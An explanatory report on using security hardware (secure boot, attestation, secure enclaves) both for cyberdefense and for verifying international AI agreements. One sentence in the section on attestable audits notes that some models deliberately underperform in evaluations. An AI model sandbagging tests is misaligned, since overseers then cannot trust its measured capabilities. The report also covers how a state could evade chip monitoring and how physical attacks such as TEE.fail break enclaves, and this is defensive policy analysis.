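# Tamper-Evident Hardware for Both Cyberdefense and AI Arms-Control Verification

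## Two uses for the same security hardware

Tamper-evident hardware keeps a trace when someone opens or alters it. It is one kind of security hardware, a category that also includes chips that protect secret keys, block unapproved software and send signed reports about their own state to a remote computer. Companies developed security hardware to protect computers from intruders. Several researchers now propose that states that had agreed to limit some uses of AI could also use it to check each other's AI chips, roughly as nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras.

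### From the phone to the data center

An ordinary phone already contains most of the parts. Every iPhone since the 5s has a small second computer on the same chip as the main processor. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes this computer as having its own processor and encrypted memory, and as designed to keep sensitive data safe even after an attacker has taken over the core of the operating system. More generally, a secure enclave (or trusted execution environment) is any isolated part of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. Confidential computing means running work inside such enclaves so that whoever operates the machine cannot see it.

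An enclave's security checks all rest on the hardware root of trust, a small part of a chip that holds secret keys and that nothing else checks. In the iPhone, it consists of start-up code that no one can change after manufacture and a random key fused into the silicon. In Apple's newer chips, the enclave generates that key itself in the factory, so neither Apple nor its suppliers hold a copy. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes such components as "inherently trusted", so they must be secure by design, and a flaw in one undermines every check that relies on it.

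Secure boot builds on the root of trust and runs only software signed by an approved party when a device starts. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. When the phone starts, the enclave checks the signature on its own operating system. If the signature is wrong, the enclave cannot be used until the next reset.

Remote attestation extends this kind of assurance to a distant party. The device sends that party a signed report identifying itself and the software it has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, which sets many of the internet's standards, gives two examples. A bank's computer might refuse to transact with a system that it does not know to be in a good state, and a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to such a system.

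The last group of terms concerns physical interference. Tamper-evident equipment shows that someone opened it, tamper-resistant equipment is hard to open, and tamper-responding equipment acts when someone opens it, for example by erasing its keys. Recent iPhones have a separate storage component that physically detects tampering and also erases the data behind the passcode after too many wrong guesses (ten, in Apple's example). The erasure responds to guessing rather than opening, but the reasoning is similar, because the owner would rather lose the data than let a thief have it.

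The AI chips in a data center have many of the same features on a much larger scale. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet-sized machine that NVIDIA lists as in full production, has 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models) and 36 general-purpose processors. A 100-megawatt site would hold about 40,000 of the GPUs. NVIDIA says its third generation of confidential computing covers the whole machine, and VentureBeat reports the machine encrypts every connection between its processors. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) traced the company's attestation system back to confidential computing on its earlier Hopper GPUs. According to the talk's abstract, the new difficulty is attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system.

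### The owner as defender and as suspect

In cyberdefense, these features protect the hardware's owner, meaning the person, company or state that possesses and runs it. A phone's owner wants protection from thieves. A ministry or power company wants to know that nobody has altered the software on its servers. An AI developer wants to stop rival firms and foreign intelligence services from obtaining its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google already checks remotely that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

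A slightly different case is the untrusted host, where a company rents computing from a cloud provider and owns its data but not the machine. The company may worry about the provider's staff or about intruders in the provider's systems. Confidential computing addresses that worry and lets customers check the provider's machines cryptographically, where they used to depend on a contract.

In verification, by contrast, one party (the prover) has to convince another (the verifier) that it is keeping a rule. The most detailed survey of how this could work for AI is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from authors mostly at the research institute RAND. The paper starts from the premise that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust a rival to do the same, because one-sided limits could put it at a strategic disadvantage.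 One rule the paper considers would require developers to test how much frontier models increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the models widely.

Checking a rule like that takes two kinds of evidence. The verifier needs to know that the prover has accurately described its declared uses of AI chips, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. Built-in security features help mostly with the chips that the verifier knows about. For example, secure boot and confidential computing could ensure that each chip keeps a log of its activity for later analysis. The analysis would have to be confidential, because no state or company will let a rival inspect its models, data and code. Baker and colleagues limit the scope to thousands of high-end chips running for months, which would exclude a phone or a university's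 small cluster.

Each feature, if it holds, then has a second reading:

| Feature | For an owner facing intruders | For a verifier who suspects the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | A hacker cannot slip altered software into the start-up | The owner cannot remove the software that logs the chip's use |
| Remote attestation | The owner learns whether a distant machine is sound before sending it data | The verifier learns what software the owner's chips have loaded |
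| Secure enclave | Data stays hidden from intruders and from the host of a rented machine | A test can run on a secret model while the model stays hidden from the verifier |
| Tamper evidence | The owner sees that an outsider opened the equipment | The verifier sees that the owner opened it |

The two right-hand columns describe the same technology used against different adversaries. In cyberdefense the hardware protects its owner, while in verification the owner is the suspect. Most of the difficulties in using one technology for both purposes come from this difference.

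The most obvious difference between the two uses is physical access. A phone thief has one phone, while a state that runs a data center has thousands of chips, its own laboratories and engineers, unrestricted access, and as much time as it likes. Commercial security features were mostly not designed for this opponent. CNAS says that they do not typically defend against "a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware" and that they need significant hardening first. Verification, as Baker and colleagues use the term, has to work even against a state determined to hide what it is doing.

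Verification also can't rely on the owner's good will. An owner who fears hackers installs updates, reports faults and buys from a reputable supplier, but one who hopes to cheat has reason to do the opposite, because they could exploit an unrepaired flaw. The supplier may not be neutral either. The chipmaker may be based in the prover's country, which worries the verifier, or in the verifier's country, which worries the prover. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification with on-chip features.

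The two uses also differ in who reads the reports. A company that attests its own servers sends the results to itself or to a customer it has chosen. Under a treaty, the results go to a rival, so the owner has good reason to worry that the device might send more than the agreement allows or contain a backdoor, a means of access or control that the owner did not agree to or does not know of. Unlike an iPhone, the hardware therefore has to satisfy two parties that each regard the other as a possible attacker.

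Some commercial hardware already enforces someone else's rules on the person who possesses it. CNAS points out that many video games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating, that the iPhone blocks unauthorized applications, and that some chip firms sell licenses that let them switch off certain features remotely. Confidential computing in the cloud goes further, since its designers assume that the machine's operator may be spying. However, gamers who cheat lack the resources of a national laboratory, and a cloud provider that attacked its own customers' enclaves would risk its business. These precedents show that companies can build and sell hardware that constrains its owner, but they are much weaker evidence that such hardware would hold against a government.

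### Who would pay for verifiable hardware

The main reason to share the hardware, despite such different adversaries, is to save money and time. A treaty that needed its own chips would have to wait for someone to design and make them, and then for data centers to install them. If it could use features already in commercial chips, it could start with chips that data centers already have.

Onni Aarne, who works on computing policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made this case in a short talk in May 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Aarne proposed that data center designers treat verifiability as one of their security goals, meaning that a center's operator or user can make checkable claims to outsiders about how the center is set up and what it is doing. Attestation and confidential computing already allow this for single components, but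 Aarne called the result a patchwork. Aarne proposed extending them to the entire building and adding physical measures, such as tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access and door controls whose records outsiders could check.

The first buyers would be commercial. The hardware would give an AI company's customers more reason to trust its service, let the company prove continuously to a regulator that it meets its security requirements, and make deployment abroad safer. International verification would come later and use the hardware these buyers had already paid for. A state might then confirm, for instance, that a particular model runs with particular safeguards or has a particular architecture, without seeing the weights.

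Baker and colleagues observe that some versions of the on-chip security features they would use for verification are "already commonplace" because of their cybersecurity benefits. NVIDIA, for example, reached its third generation of confidential computing without a treaty requiring it.

Ammann and Dalrymple (2025), in an essay for the think tank IFP, extend the argument from security to trust between buyers and sellers. They compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers held back because only sellers knew how worn a car was. Trade increased once sellers could prove the mileage. Similarly, AI developers want to make credible claims about their models without revealing their methods, data center companies want to prove that nobody has read or altered a customer's work, and customers want to know that they are getting the model they are paying for. Ruiloba Portilla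 (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, a study that Aarne mentored, notes that a provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model and that users would have no reliable way to detect it.

This demand is more limited than the odometer comparison suggests, as the IFP essay acknowledges. The essay predicts that companies will not develop the full technology on their own, or not in time for the data centers of the next few years, because no single firm has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and because markets tend to undersupply public goods such as security. It proposes a public or partly private program of about $30 million over three years to produce a working prototype that industry could then adopt. The proposed design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, adds a tamper-responding enclosure and a separate checking processor to the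 AI chip, neither of which ordinary customers are asking for today.

Commercial demand pays for the security features but probably not for the hardening that a treaty needs. Commercial and treaty needs are closest when an AI developer fears a foreign intelligence service, because that attacker has a state's resources. A developer that installs its models in a foreign data center may also have to assume that the attacker has physical access to the machines. CNAS argues that much of the threat is the same for both uses, so research on protecting model weights would also make chips more trustworthy in the hands of a hostile owner. Protecting weights looks like the commercial motive most likely to lead companies to buy the right kind of protection. But a developer chooses its own supplier and keeps its own keys, which two rival states could not both do for the same hardware.

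### The position in December 2026

Basic security features such as secure boot, attestation and enclaves are already standard in phones, and CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA had many of the functions verification would need. NVIDIA has since extended confidential computing to the full rack. It has also released Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that NVIDIA says combines an inventory of a customer's GPUs with integrity checks and attestation. The service is optional and customers install it themselves, so it is a tool for cyberdefense rather than verification.

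Existing security hardware lacks protections that would hold against its owner. Baker and colleagues wrote that, as of 2025, dedicated designs for secure boot, confidential computing and on-chip tamper-proofing still had to be developed, openly published and thoroughly vetted, and chipmakers would then have to adopt them. Without substantial progress, they write, a determined state could probably get around both the on-chip methods and the external monitoring devices that might supplement them. Existing chips that turn out to be insecure might need replacing. Standards are also lacking. Aarne stressed that governments cannot mandate verifiability, or make agreements about it, without precise specifications.

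No public agreement between states appears to use these features to check AI chips. The United States and China have moved closer on AI in other ways. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents after a September summit in Washington. In November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how that promise will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips, but it would be one country's export rule, with no reciprocal checks. It was still pending in mid-November,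 according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Interest in the tools is growing nonetheless. According to Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On November 24, a group that included American and Chinese researchers published a joint study of what the two countries could verify together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both sides accept will take further research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

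## How a chip proves what software it is running

Secure boot controls which software a chip loads, and remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what it has loaded. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs support both. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) presents what it calls the first in-depth examination of the system, using the H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so the researchers worked from patents, talks, forum posts and their own experiments, and had to infer some steps. NVIDIA now offers attestation on Hopper, its successor Blackwell and the current Rubin generation, whose internals may differ from the H100's.

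### Checking signatures at start-up

Besides the circuits that do AI calculations, an H100 GPU contains several small processors that manage start-up, security and memory. Each runs firmware, the low-level software that controls a piece of hardware. NVIDIA designed the H100 on the assumption that an attacker might control the server, remotely or in person, and try to install altered firmware on the GPU.

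Secure boot is a chain of checks in which each processor verifies the next one's firmware before starting it. The checks use hashes and public keys. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different hash. A public key is the openly shared counterpart of a secret signing key, and anyone can use it to check signatures made with the secret key.

On the H100, the chain starts with the Foundation Security Processor. Code in this processor's read-only memory checks its firmware, and in some systems a separate security chip made by Microchip checks it too. The Foundation Security Processor then receives the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, it starts a small first piece of that firmware, which fetches and authenticates the rest. The GPU System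 Processor then verifies and starts SEC2, a processor that supports confidential computing. This last step cannot be observed from outside the GPU, so Gu and colleagues suppose that it uses the same kind of signature check.

A signature proves where firmware came from, but an owner also wants to know whether the GPU is secure. Gu and colleagues point out that authentic firmware can contain vulnerabilities, that NVIDIA may have withdrawn its approval since signing it, and that anyone with access to the host machine can change the GPU's security settings. Attestation shows the GPU's firmware versions and security settings to someone outside the machine, who can then decide whether to trust it.

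### From a fixed key to a signed report

Each GPU leaves the factory with its own secret key in the chip's fuses, where nobody can change it. According to NVIDIA's patents, only SEC2 can access this identity key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

The GPU signs reports with an attestation key, not with its identity key. At start-up, it computes hashes, called measurements, of the first piece of firmware and some of its security fuses. It derives a pair of attestation keys from these measurements and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for them. The key that signs reports therefore depends on the early firmware as well as on the individual chip.

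When someone wants to check the GPU, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. A checking program generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and requests a report. A user's outline of the process on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, begins with this step. The nonce ties the report to this request, so nobody can present an old report, from a time when the software was still sound, as a new one.
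2. The GPU returns a report signed with its attestation key. On the H100, the report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions.
3. The program checks a chain of five certificates, from the one for the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, on which the others depend. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an NVIDIA service to learn whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.
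4. With the certificates confirmed, the program checks the signature on the report.
5. The program looks up the hashes it should expect. NVIDIA publishes a signed file of them, called a reference integrity manifest, for each driver and firmware release. The program downloads the files for the versions named in the report, checks their signatures and compares the values. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.

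The service that supplies the expected values covers network cards and switches as well as GPU drivers and firmware, according to an excerpt from its April 2025 catalog on an IETF wiki page.

A failed check also gives the owner some idea of what went wrong. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate true-or-false results for the signature on the report and for the signatures on the files of expected values, along with the certificates' expiration dates and revocation status. If every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and send it confidential work.

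Another company can run the checking service. Intel (2026) offers one that attests NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs together with the secure enclave on the server's main processor. This gives customers a second check on the comparison, but proof of the GPU's identity still depends on a certificate from NVIDIA.

### What the owner of a fleet learns

Attestation helps a company or ministry with thousands of GPUs detect counterfeit parts, altered firmware and missing updates, which are hard to find by looking at a machine. NVIDIA claims that attestation proves cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. A counterfeit would lack a secret key with a valid NVIDIA certificate, and altered firmware would produce the wrong hash. An old release may still have a valid signature and start normally, but the version numbers in the attestation report show its age.

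NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026 according to Converge Digest (2026), automates these checks. A small program on each server collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA says the checks run daily or on demand and the results appear in the owner's GPU inventory. Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It can monitor Hopper GPUs, but attesting them requires NVIDIA's separate confidential computing tools.

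A large machine also contains switches and network cards, which carry data between the GPUs and run their own firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation for several of these, including the NVLink 6 switch and the ConnectX-9 network card, both used in the Vera Rubin rack. Combining all the attestation reports is harder than collecting them. At the Confidential Computing Summit, NVIDIA's engineers named open problems including inconsistent implementations across the industry, gaps in the standards for attestation policy, and the difficulty of binding components together so that one device cannot stand in for another.

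A chip can fail a check without having been tampered with. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off faulty memory channels so that the GPU keeps working. This repair changes the GPU's physical measurements, and the check fails because older drivers do not recognize the new values. NVIDIA says in an advisory that these failures are not a security vulnerability. An owner should be able to fix the problem by updating the driver, but rival states could mistake the same failure for evidence of cheating. A treaty would therefore need an agreed way to tell repairs from violations.

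Governments have already become interested in these reports. Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service, but on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The requirement makes a tool for owners part of a check on them, which is a step toward using it to verify a treaty. But only one government conducts these audits, and NVIDIA's announcement mentions only the chips' identity and location, not what they compute.

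### Signed records of what the chips did

An NVIDIA attestation report covers firmware, drivers and settings, but a treaty would usually concern facts such as which model a cluster trained or whether the model passed a safety test. Baker and colleagues propose using attestation to verify such facts indirectly, through the system software (the firmware and operating system), which can constrain everything else a chip does. If the verifier can be sure that a chip runs approved system software, it can rely on that software to keep signed records of the chip's work.

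They call these records workload certificates. One certificate might confirm that a trained model came from specific code and data, and another that a piece of text came from a specific model in response to a specific input. A limited version already exists as open-source software. The treaty version would have to work even when the prover wants to mislead the verifier, so Baker and colleagues outline a longer procedure for it.

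When loading a job onto the cluster, the prover first declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which parts of memory or network traffic will hold the model weights, the training data and the users' data. The prover doesn't need to declare the code separately, because it has to load the code anyway.

The system software then tests the declaration against what the chips do. Activity inside the cluster is more informative than what enters or leaves it, because a prover could disguise the training data going in or the model coming out. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results in all-reduce operations, which involve the model weights. If the supposed weights took no part in these operations, the declaration would look doubtful.

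The system software could run these tests directly on the cluster, or the verifier could run them in a secure enclave, which would hide their details from the prover. The system software could also sign a log of the data for the verifier to test later, in an enclave or on a separate cluster that the verifier trusts. The same options exist for testing whether the model obeys the rule, for instance with a safety evaluation.

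Accurate records are of little use if the prover can withhold the incriminating ones. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest several methods, which a treaty could combine, for making the records comprehensive as well as authentic. Each chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has made. The verifier would request this count with a fresh nonce, as in ordinary attestation, and compare it with the number of certificates received. Chips could also stay powered continuously and hold the certificates in memory. A more forceful method would disable some of a chip's functions unless it received confirmation that its certificates had arrived, which would give the verifier some control over the prover's hardware.

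In compute accounting, each certificate also includes the amount of computation the job used. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips and the prover says they ran without interruption for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates add up to only 6 million, the prover has to explain the other 1.2 million. The method depends on the verifier knowing how many chips there are.

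A cluster could also mix chips that keep records with chips that do not. To prevent this, compliant chips could require every other chip in the cluster to show a certificate signed by the verifier. Alternatively, the main processor could record the identity of every chip in the cluster, which would reveal any chips added or left out.

### What the hardware needs first

One of the two prerequisites for all of this is secure boot that the prover cannot secretly disable. Baker and colleagues note that hardware often lets its owner switch secure boot off, which is reasonable when the feature exists for the owner's benefit. Under a treaty, using that switch would count as tampering. They do not require secure boot to be impossible to disable, but it must at least be tamper-evident, against both physical and digital interference. If it is only tamper-evident, inspectors have to visit at random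 to look for signs of tampering. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a similar standard, modeled on nuclear inspections, rather than attempting absolute tamper-proofing.

An attestation report describes the chip at one moment, which matters much more to a verifier than to an owner. An owner who checks daily will find altered firmware within about a day, which is late but still useful. A prover who knew the schedule could comply during the check and do something else the rest of the day. The recording software therefore has to be present at all times. Baker and colleagues suggest a firmware update that removes the option to disable secure boot, but note that vendors who tried this before left exploitable flaws. Other possibilities are a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, attestation requests at random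 times that require a quick answer, and electricity meters outside the chip.

The other prerequisite is a private key that the prover cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence. The verifier accepts a record because only an approved chip could have signed it. A prover who could read the key, or replace it with another that the verifier accepted, could sign false records. The key therefore has to be protected from the chip's owner, whereas ordinary attestation mostly has to protect it from intruders and dishonest administrators.

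The proposal is still far from a working system. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem how system software can reliably identify a prover's code, models and data when the prover may be trying to obscure them. Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance, sorted them by readiness, and concluded that those a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering of computation, are also the least mature. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and network traffic, but their designers built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against an adversary. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

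### What a valid report leaves open

Approved software may still be unsafe even if a report passes every check, with a certified device key and software hashes that match the expected values. A matching hash shows only that the software is the version someone approved. Linux, the operating system that runs much of the world's server software, has millions of lines of code, and Baker and colleagues note that people found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years despite decades of scrutiny.

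Defenders deal with software flaws by installing updates, and attestation helps by showing which machines have missed them. A verifier, however, cannot count on the prover to report flaws in the recording software. Baker and colleagues think securing this software is more manageable than the figures for Linux suggest, because an operating system for this purpose could do much less and so be much smaller. Some existing hypervisors, programs that isolate the systems sharing a machine from one another, expose tens of thousands of lines of code to attack instead of millions. At that size, it may become practical to prove mathematically that the software meets its specification.

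The parties also have to agree on the expected values. NVIDIA's files show which software NVIDIA released. A company that buys from NVIDIA will normally trust those files, but rival states might not. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could produce the values together by simulating a compliant start-up inside a secure enclave, so that neither has to reveal private code.

A valid report also does not establish that the hardware is sound. The chip measures its own software, so the result is only as reliable as the circuits and the earliest code that do the measuring. If someone altered that code before the chip reached its owner, the chip could report itself as normal. Accidental flaws are also common. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of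 trust. Manufacturers usually cannot repair circuit flaws after production, though they can fix some flaws in firmware.

This matters to defenders too, but most can tolerate some uncertainty, because an attacker who needs a rare hardware flaw will often look for an easier target. Attestation adds to an owner's existing protections, while a verifier who relied on it alone would have no other safeguard if the hardware proved faulty.

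The last gap is that a chip sends a report only when asked. This is almost entirely a problem for the verifier. A defender may overlook a few machines, but can compare the attestation results with purchase records and network logs. A state that wanted to break an agreement would leave the relevant chips off the list it gives the verifier.

Verifiers can use workload certificates, through the certificate counts and compute accounting, to look for undeclared work in known data centers, but not in a hidden data center whose chips were never part of the scheme. Chips that refuse to run forbidden work would help in principle, but the verifier would first have to find the factories that make chips and perhaps the older clusters that lack the feature. To find them, Baker and colleagues propose using satellite images, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

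## Secure enclaves and the problem of physical access

Attestation lets a distant party check what software a machine has loaded, but it does not stop the machine's operator from reading the data that software handles. Secure enclaves add that protection, which could let a rival test a state's AI models without seeing them. However, the companies that make today's enclaves do not promise protection against someone who can open the machine.

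### Running a model on someone else's machine

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (an AI security company that now publishes as Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how an AI developer could run its model in a data center it does not control. The arrangement also includes a user, who sends questions to the model, and a provider, who owns and runs the machines. The developer wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the other two, and the user wants to hide the questions and answers. But the processor needs all of this unencrypted to do the calculation. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but in 2025 they were still impractical for large models.

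The unencrypted data stays inside an enclave. The hardware keeps even the operating system out, encrypts the enclave's memory, and turns off debugging tools, which could reveal or change what the program is doing. An operator with full control of the machine could disable protection that relied on software alone.

The operator must not get the decryption keys either, so the enclave receives them only after a valid attestation. For the weights, the design works like this:

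1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them with the provider. The key that decrypts them stays in a separate key management service.
2. The enclave starts up and creates a temporary public key, whose secret counterpart stays inside the enclave.
3. The enclave sends the key service a signed attestation report that includes this public key.
4. The key service checks that the report describes approved software. If it does, the service encrypts the key for the weights with the enclave's public key, so that only this enclave can recover it.
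5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and loads the model.

The user's computer can similarly check the enclave's report and then encrypt the question so that only the enclave can read it.

The user gets something like an encrypted messaging service with the model at the other end. Neither the provider nor the developer can read the conversation, and the user can check that the enclave's program does not keep a copy. The developer can put a model in another company's cloud, or on a customer's own premises, without revealing its weights. A system can offer one protection without the other. For example, if the provider decrypts questions before passing them to the enclave, the weights stay hidden but the provider can read the questions.

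Every party needs to be able to inspect the enclave's program, since it handles everyone's secrets. Reading the source code is not enough, because whoever compiles it could add something to the finished program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's main remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the results are identical. Rival states could do this without trusting each other's programmers.

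The parties also have to decide who runs the key service. A cloud provider that runs it can decrypt the weights, which undermines the arrangement. The developer can instead run the service itself or place it inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires the enclave option for models that need protection from state-backed attackers.

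### Testing a model that stays secret

In verification, an inspector's test must stay secret, like a user's question, because a developer who had seen it could train the model to pass. Until recently, either the evaluator had to risk sending its questions to the developer, or the developer had to risk giving the evaluator its weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of proprietary models needs privacy for both sides, and that existing methods are especially weak at protecting the evaluator.

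*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the developer loads an encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and test code into the same enclave. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the test code from interfering with anything else. It then releases a single overall score, with a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the code.

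The statement goes into a public log. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, the enclave can compare the model's hash with the log and confirm that it is the model that received the score. A treaty would need a similar check, because a state could otherwise submit a harmless model for testing and deploy a different one. The check works only where the deployed model also runs in an enclave. A valid score also does not prove that the model performed as well as it could, and Schnabl and colleagues note that some models deliberately underperform in evaluations.

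The prototype was slow and expensive, mostly because it ran on ordinary processors without a GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Using a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the prototype produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens per second at 12 cents per 100,000. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent and the uncompressed one 58.9 percent.

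GPU enclaves greatly reduce the slowdown, to less than 5 percent according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. The paper describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial ran on an H100 and used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins for the secrets.

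A researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data. Both organizations then reviewed and signed the code, along with rules on who could see the output. The stand-ins travelled, encrypted, to the enclave only after both had signed. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computers needed 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, which would presumably take rival governments much longer.

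The trial did not solve the problem of hiding the model's architecture, which the researcher could see in full. That did not matter for GPT-2, but a developer would want to hide the architecture of a frontier model.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google could not see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organizations tested the model in turn. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute used unreleased questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

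*Double Blind Evals* (2026) gives the technical details of the test with the MLCommons questions. The questions covered hazards such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and no model had processed them before. The test used one H100 and TDX, Intel's technology for turning a whole virtual machine into an enclave.

The pilot showed that two organizations can do this with real secrets, but it ran in Google's own cloud, so Google owned both the model and the machine that tested it. That is probably good enough for evaluators who mainly want to keep their questions out of future training data. A treaty verifier, however, would rely on the enclave to withstand attacks by the inspected party on that party's own premises.

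### What the chipmakers promise

According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, academic researchers showed in October 2025 that a person with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat current Intel and AMD enclaves and, through them, NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Their work is known as TEE.fail.

Both chipmakers replied that they do not promise their products will withstand such physical attacks. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025), a short advisory, that the research does not change its earlier position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and added that it does not plan a fix.

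An earlier Intel white paper said that TDX protects against most software-based attacks and "many hardware-based attacks", and that customers could use it without having to trust the cloud platform's operators. The word "many" makes this consistent with the advisory, but a customer could easily conclude that the operator is no longer a security concern.

Chipmakers sometimes fix problems they have not promised to fix. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released firmware updates in December 2025 for a separate problem that also required physical access, although it still classed the problem as out of scope. A treaty could not rely on such fixes, because AMD had no obligation to release them.

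For most commercial customers, the chipmakers' position is reasonable. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes the armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at a Google data center. Its author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that depends on enclaves, and still concludes that trusting a data center's physical security is the most practical option. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing until 2025 and saw its purpose as making it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customer data. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, similarly aims only to make spying by the operator "not an economically or logically viable attack".

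These reassurances do not help a verifier who suspects the building's owner. The owner employs the guards, and a state might accept costs that would deter a company. If the test runs in the prover's building, a broken enclave could expose the verifier's questions or produce a false result with a valid signature, while running it in the verifier's building puts the prover's weights at risk. Either location gives one side a reason to object.

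Some defenders also face the problem of physical access. For models whose theft would be dangerous, the RAND report on model weights calls for enclaves that protect against physical attacks, which is more than Intel and AMD currently promise.

### Evidence about the building

A software update cannot fix the weakness in existing chips, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The main published response has been to supply evidence of where a machine is and who controls it. An ordinary Intel attestation identifies the processor and the software but not the building, so one from a guarded data center looks the same as one from a private laboratory.

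Amazon and Microsoft each sign their own cloud attestations, indicating that the machine is in one of the company's facilities. When the forum post appeared in 2026, Google offered no such signature for ordinary TDX machines, though it was reportedly working on one. It did sign statements for its Confidential Space service, which the Gemini pilot used. Intel has published a method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that would let any data center operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Intel had not yet released the tools for it, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

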